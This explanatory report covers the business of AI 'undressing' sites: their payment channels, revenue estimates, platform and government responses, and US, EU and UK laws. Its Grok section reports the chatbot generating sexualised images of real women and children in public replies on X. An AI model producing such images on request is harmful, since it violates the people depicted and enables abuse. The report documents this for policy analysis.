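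Three years later, the names of familiar payment companies still appeared on undressing sites. ISD's automated survey of 181 sites detected Square on 39, Stripe on about 25 and PayPal on 20. The survey detected only names or bits of code, and some sites may have displayed a logo to look trustworthy without having an account. ISD also examined 28 sites by hand, following the payment process through to the company handling the money, and found that card payments often went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees what looks like an ordinary card checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency, and the bank may have little chance to recognise what the customer is buying. ISD does not report how many of the 28 sites worked this way.

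At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Many undressing bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments. One website with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruited people to collect customers' payments through their personal accounts, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Services paid in these ways may have no merchant account for a payment company to close.

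### How much do the websites earn?

The 2023 report doesn't estimate revenue. The 2025 investigation led by Lakatos put revenue at up to $36 million a year. Outsiders can't see the providers' accounts, so any such estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how many visitors pay and how much they spend.

Revenue depends heavily on how many visitors pay. If the estimate of $36 million a year covers all 85 websites, which have 18.5 million visitors a month, it works out at 16 cents per monthly visitor. The sites would take in that much if about one visitor in 60 spent $10, which is believable for a business that gives away free samples. If only one in 200 spent $10, annual revenue would be about $11 million, and if one in 20 did, it would be $111 million. Traffic figures alone aren't enough to tell which of these is closest.

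The "up to" estimate is therefore an upper limit rather than a best guess, and it covers only websites. It excludes sales in the app stores and spending on bots inside Telegram, and there is no good estimate of the Telegram spending.

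## How was the report used, and what have platforms and governments done?

Bloomberg's Murphy covered the report on the day it came out and asked the large platforms about the services. Murphy had found that one provider was paying for sponsored content on YouTube and came first in results for the word "nudify". Google said it had reviewed the adverts and was removing those that broke its rules. Meta began blocking search terms associated with undressing apps after Murphy's questions. TikTok had already blocked "undress" and warned users who searched for it that the word might be linked to content that broke its guidelines. X and Reddit, the two platforms on which Graphika had counted referral links, did not reply.

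This is the clearest case of the report leading to action, although the companies were answering a journalist. The action was also narrow, because blocking a search term doesn't stop people from following a link in a reply or searching on Google. Adverts for the services were still appearing on Facebook and Instagram in 2026.

### Who cited the figures?

Murphy's story treated the count of visitors as a count of people, but the officials and campaigners who cited the report later were mostly more careful. In July 2024 Julie Inman Grant, the head of Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gave evidence to a Senate committee on a bill against sharing sexual deepfakes. In eSafety's *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement*, Inman Grant named Graphika and gave its figure of a 2,408% increase in referral links on Reddit and X in 2023. The number is correct, and it supports Inman Grant's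 point that undressing apps were increasingly visible on mainstream social media. It was less relevant to the bill, which dealt with people who transmit the images, than to another measure Inman Grant was promoting, a set of mandatory standards for companies that make or host such apps.

Inman Grant also said that explicit deepfakes had increased by as much as 550% "year on year" since 2019. That figure comes from a 2023 study by the company Home Security Heroes, which reported a 550% increase over the whole four years. A 550% increase means 6.5 times as many videos, while the same increase every year for four years would mean about 1,800 times as many. Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues*, a chapter of the committee's report, repeats the mistake. It also repeats eSafety's concern about the apps' "sophisticated monetisation tactics", but omits the 2,408% figure, and none of its 231 footnotes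 names Graphika. The committee recommended the bill, which became law later that year.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Price (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee all three of Graphika's figures. Price is a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography in general as well as against abuse. The testimony keeps the term "unique visitors" and quotes the report's key finding on referral links word for word. It differs slightly in saying that the 52 Telegram groups were used to create images, whereas Lakatos wrote that people used them to access the services. Price put the figures in a section on how deepfakes target women, but they can't show this because they measure visitors, links and group members, not the people in the pictures.

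For that point, Price also cited Home Security Heroes, which reported that 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic and 99% of the people targeted in them were women. Inman Grant quoted the same percentages, as did the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) in an article on undressing apps. These figures may well be more familiar to legislators than anything in Graphika's report.

None of this shows that the report influenced a law. Price testified on 21 May 2025, two days after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, and was arguing for further bills. While the act was still before the House, Bond (2025) argued for passing it in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a memorandum to members. Bond, a former Justice Department official, drew on a survey of schools, FBI warnings and testimony from families, and did not mention Graphika. One of the witnesses, Anna McAdams, had told senators that Snapchat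 took nearly nine months to remove fake nudes of her daughters, which a classmate had made from their social media photographs. Such testimony probably helped the act more than any estimate of web traffic did.

Researchers cite the report too. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped fund ISD's 2026 survey, which repeats Graphika's figures and has a chapter on regulation, so the figures have at least reached people who advise governments. But the survey came out in August, after the main British laws had passed.

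Graphika took a position only later, in a post on its blog ten days after Trump signed the act. In *Taking It Down Means Taking On a Thriving Industry of Sexualized Deepfakes*, McCord and Kelly (2025) called the act "a meaningful step" and wrote that the next challenge was the commercial services themselves.

### Measures against the businesses

In May 2024, the White House asked payment companies to stop serving sites that trade in nonconsensual intimate images, and asked app stores to require developers to prevent their apps from making them. These requests had no legal force. That September, the payment services Cash App and Square said they would do more to curb payments to such sites, but in 2026 ISD still detected Square's name or code on dozens of undressing sites. Apple and Google were still removing openly labelled undressing apps two years after the White House's request.

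In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 heavily used websites under California's law against unfair business practices, which lets a city act without waiting for a victim to sue. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, according to Chiu's office. One company had settled, paying $100,000 and accepting a permanent injunction. If the 85 sites in the investigation that Lakatos led earned the maximum estimate of $36 million a year, the average site took in about $420,000, so the penalty was worth roughly three months of one site's revenue. Losing the ten sites probably hurt the business more than the penalty did, at least until their customers found others.

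Meta also sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 to stop it from advertising undressing apps on Meta's platforms. In Australia, the regulator eSafety took action against two services that together had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. School pupils had used them to make images of classmates, and one of the options was "schoolgirl". The Britain-based company behind the services later withdrew them from Australia. People there could still use other sites, but the regulator had removed both services from the whole country without having to prosecute any of their users.

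American states have mostly concentrated on individuals. Bond writes that nearly every state has a law against abusing intimate images and that a growing number cover fakes, though their scope varies widely. A few have gone further. California changed its law in 2025 to make it easier to sue businesses that knowingly supply services to sites making such images. PBS's *Authorities struggle to stop AI tools generating nude images without consent* reports that Minnesota has passed a bill aimed at the undressing tools themselves. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general also wrote to search engines and payment companies, asking them to do more. Their letter made much the same requests as the White House's appeal, which suggests they thought the voluntary approach had achieved little.

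### The Take It Down Act

The federal act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

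The act does not make it an offence to create a fake nude of an adult and keep it, although a guest on PBS described the law as "criminalizing the creation of the images". A website that delivers the picture only to the customer who ordered it has arguably not published anything, so the act does not cover most of the providers' business. The DEFIANCE Act, one of the bills that Price supported, would let victims sue over the making of an image as well as its distribution. The Senate passed it in January 2026. The law was already stricter for images of children. In November 2023, a court in North Carolina sentenced a child psychiatrist to 40 years in prison in a case involving AI-altered pictures of minors.

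In April 2026, an Ohio man who had published AI-made sexual images pleaded guilty in what appears to have been the first conviction under the Take It Down Act. There is little evidence yet on whether the act's removal rule works. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no fall in forum activity after the House passed the act, but their data ended in 2025, months before platforms had to comply.

Free-speech groups objected mainly to the removal rule. In February 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology and others wrote to the Senate that the bill's criminal part had "appropriate exceptions" for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern, but the removal part had none. They expected platforms to take down lawful images as a result. The Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly wrote that the rule could apply to almost any image with intimate or sexual content.

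Bond replies that the critics have misread the bill. The removal part uses the same definition of an intimate image as the criminal part, and both borrow it from a 2022 law that lets victims sue. That law has exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern, so Bond thinks the removal rule has them too. But Bond's own footnotes place the definition in subsection (a) of the 2022 law and the exceptions in subsection (b). The new act borrows the definition, and it is far from obvious that it also borrows the exceptions. Bond is right that the term has a definition, but that doesn't answer the complaint about exceptions.

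The removal rule applies only to images published without consent, which should protect most commercial pornography. But a platform has 48 hours to decide whether a stranger's request is truthful. It risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, while the act protects it from liability if it removes one in good faith by mistake, so a cautious company will tend to remove whatever anyone reports. Price compares the process to the one for copyright complaints, but the act doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted an image contest its removal, as the copyright process does.

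Bond also argues that courts would uphold the act because such images have little or no protection under the First Amendment. The best support for this is two appeals court rulings, in 2005 and 2011, that the Constitution does not protect sexual images made by combining a real child's face with another person's body. But courts have long given governments more room to protect children than adults. For adults, Bond argues partly that the images are obscene, citing a survey in which 73% of people said they would report a deepfake of someone close to them. Obscenity is a legal test, and a survey about reporting can't show that an image meets it. Bond's fallback argument is that the harm to victims far outweighs any "theoretical" harm to commercial speech. This is a reasonable defence of punishing people who publish fake nudes, which the letter's signatories had objected to much less, but a weaker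 defence of a removal process that could easily have included a right of appeal.

### Grok

Until the end of 2025, most of these measures were designed for fake nudes made with dedicated services. Then X users began asking Grok to put women and children into bikinis and sexualised poses, and it did so in public replies. The Nightly's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner ‘deeply concerned’ by sexual images created by Grok* contrasts Grok with the dedicated apps that eSafety had already acted against, since Grok made the same capability available to X's more than half a billion monthly users. That is over 12 times the monthly visitors to all 181 websites in ISD's survey, though most people on X never asked for such an image.

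Grok also lacked the weak points that regulators had learned to look for. An undressing service has to find customers, persuade a payment company to accept it and stay in the app stores. Grok already had an audience, paying subscribers and a place in both stores, and it had many legitimate uses, so nobody could simply cut it off as an illegal business. But it had an identifiable owner with a great deal to lose, which made it more responsive to public pressure than most undressing sites would have been. In January 2026 X first restricted image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

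Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, called the images "disgraceful" and said all options were open, including a ban. Olliers' *New Law Criminalises Deepfake Creation* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation into X. The European Commission opened its own later that month.

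The Commission was using the EU's law on large platforms, because the EU's criminal rules on these images are not yet fully in place. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, making a fake sexual image of someone and then sharing it publicly without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Like the American act, the directive does not cover an image that its maker keeps private, though member states can go further. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments also backed amending the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that make such images.

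### British law and its gaps

Britain has gone further than the EU directive or the American act by criminalising both making the images and supplying the tools. Sharing a sexual deepfake was already illegal there, but making one of an adult was not. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* (2026) describes a woman who discovered that her closest friend was behind the abuse of her images, but the police told her that no crime had been committed.

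In June 2025, Parliament approved an offence of creating such images or asking someone else to create them, but the government had not brought it into force when the Grok scandal broke. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the House of Commons in January that it would come into force "this week", according to PYMNTS. Olliers writes that it did so on 6 February and that the uproar had added urgency. The scandal is therefore much more likely than Graphika's report to have influenced the law, though only its timing, since Parliament had already approved the offence.

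The proposal to ban supplying tools also predates the scandal. According to the law firm Wiggin, the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to Kendall in January to ask what had happened to it. Kendall answered that the ban would cover tools "designed to create non-consensual intimate images" and would form part of the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Kingsley Napley (2026) says the act takes effect on 29 June, although individual sections of British acts often come into force at different times.

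*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) calls the banned tools "purported intimate image generators". The word "purported" suggests that the offence depends on how a supplier presents a tool, so a site could break the law by advertising fake nudes even if it never produced any. This would be more useful against the scam sites that Indicator found among Meta's advertisers than against a general-purpose model. PYMNTS describes Grok's "racy mode" as among the things the government wanted to criminalise, but xAI could argue that it designed Grok for many other purposes and never presented it as an undressing tool. For companies like xAI, Ofcom's powers over X may matter more than the new offence.

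Campaigners welcomed the creation offence but thought it left too much undone. In End Violence Against Women's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law*, a coalition of women's organisations complained that the government had taken over a year to bring the offence into force. They asked for proper enforcement, tighter regulation of technology companies and a way for victims to seek justice in the civil courts.

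On 18 February, UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced an amendment requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. According to DLA Piper's *Algorithm To Advantage* (2026), the proposal also included digital fingerprinting to block re-uploads, and Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover. These measures apply mainly to the platforms where images spread. ISD, writing after the act had passed, still found too little oversight of app stores and payment systems.

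Enforcement is harder to judge so soon. Linzi Penman of DLA Piper welcomes the creation offence as a powerful tool for the police but thinks questions remain about how effectively it will be enforced. People make these images in private, and many victims never learn of them. Providers are easier to find because they have to advertise, and the supply offence gives the police a reason to look. But many providers operate from abroad, where British police can do little about them if they are anonymous. The company that eSafety pursued was in Britain, so at least some of the trade is within the reach of British police.

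The request for civil remedies has received the weakest response. The new offences punish offenders and the removal rule places duties on platforms, but neither gives victims a right to sue like the one the DEFIANCE Act would create in the United States.
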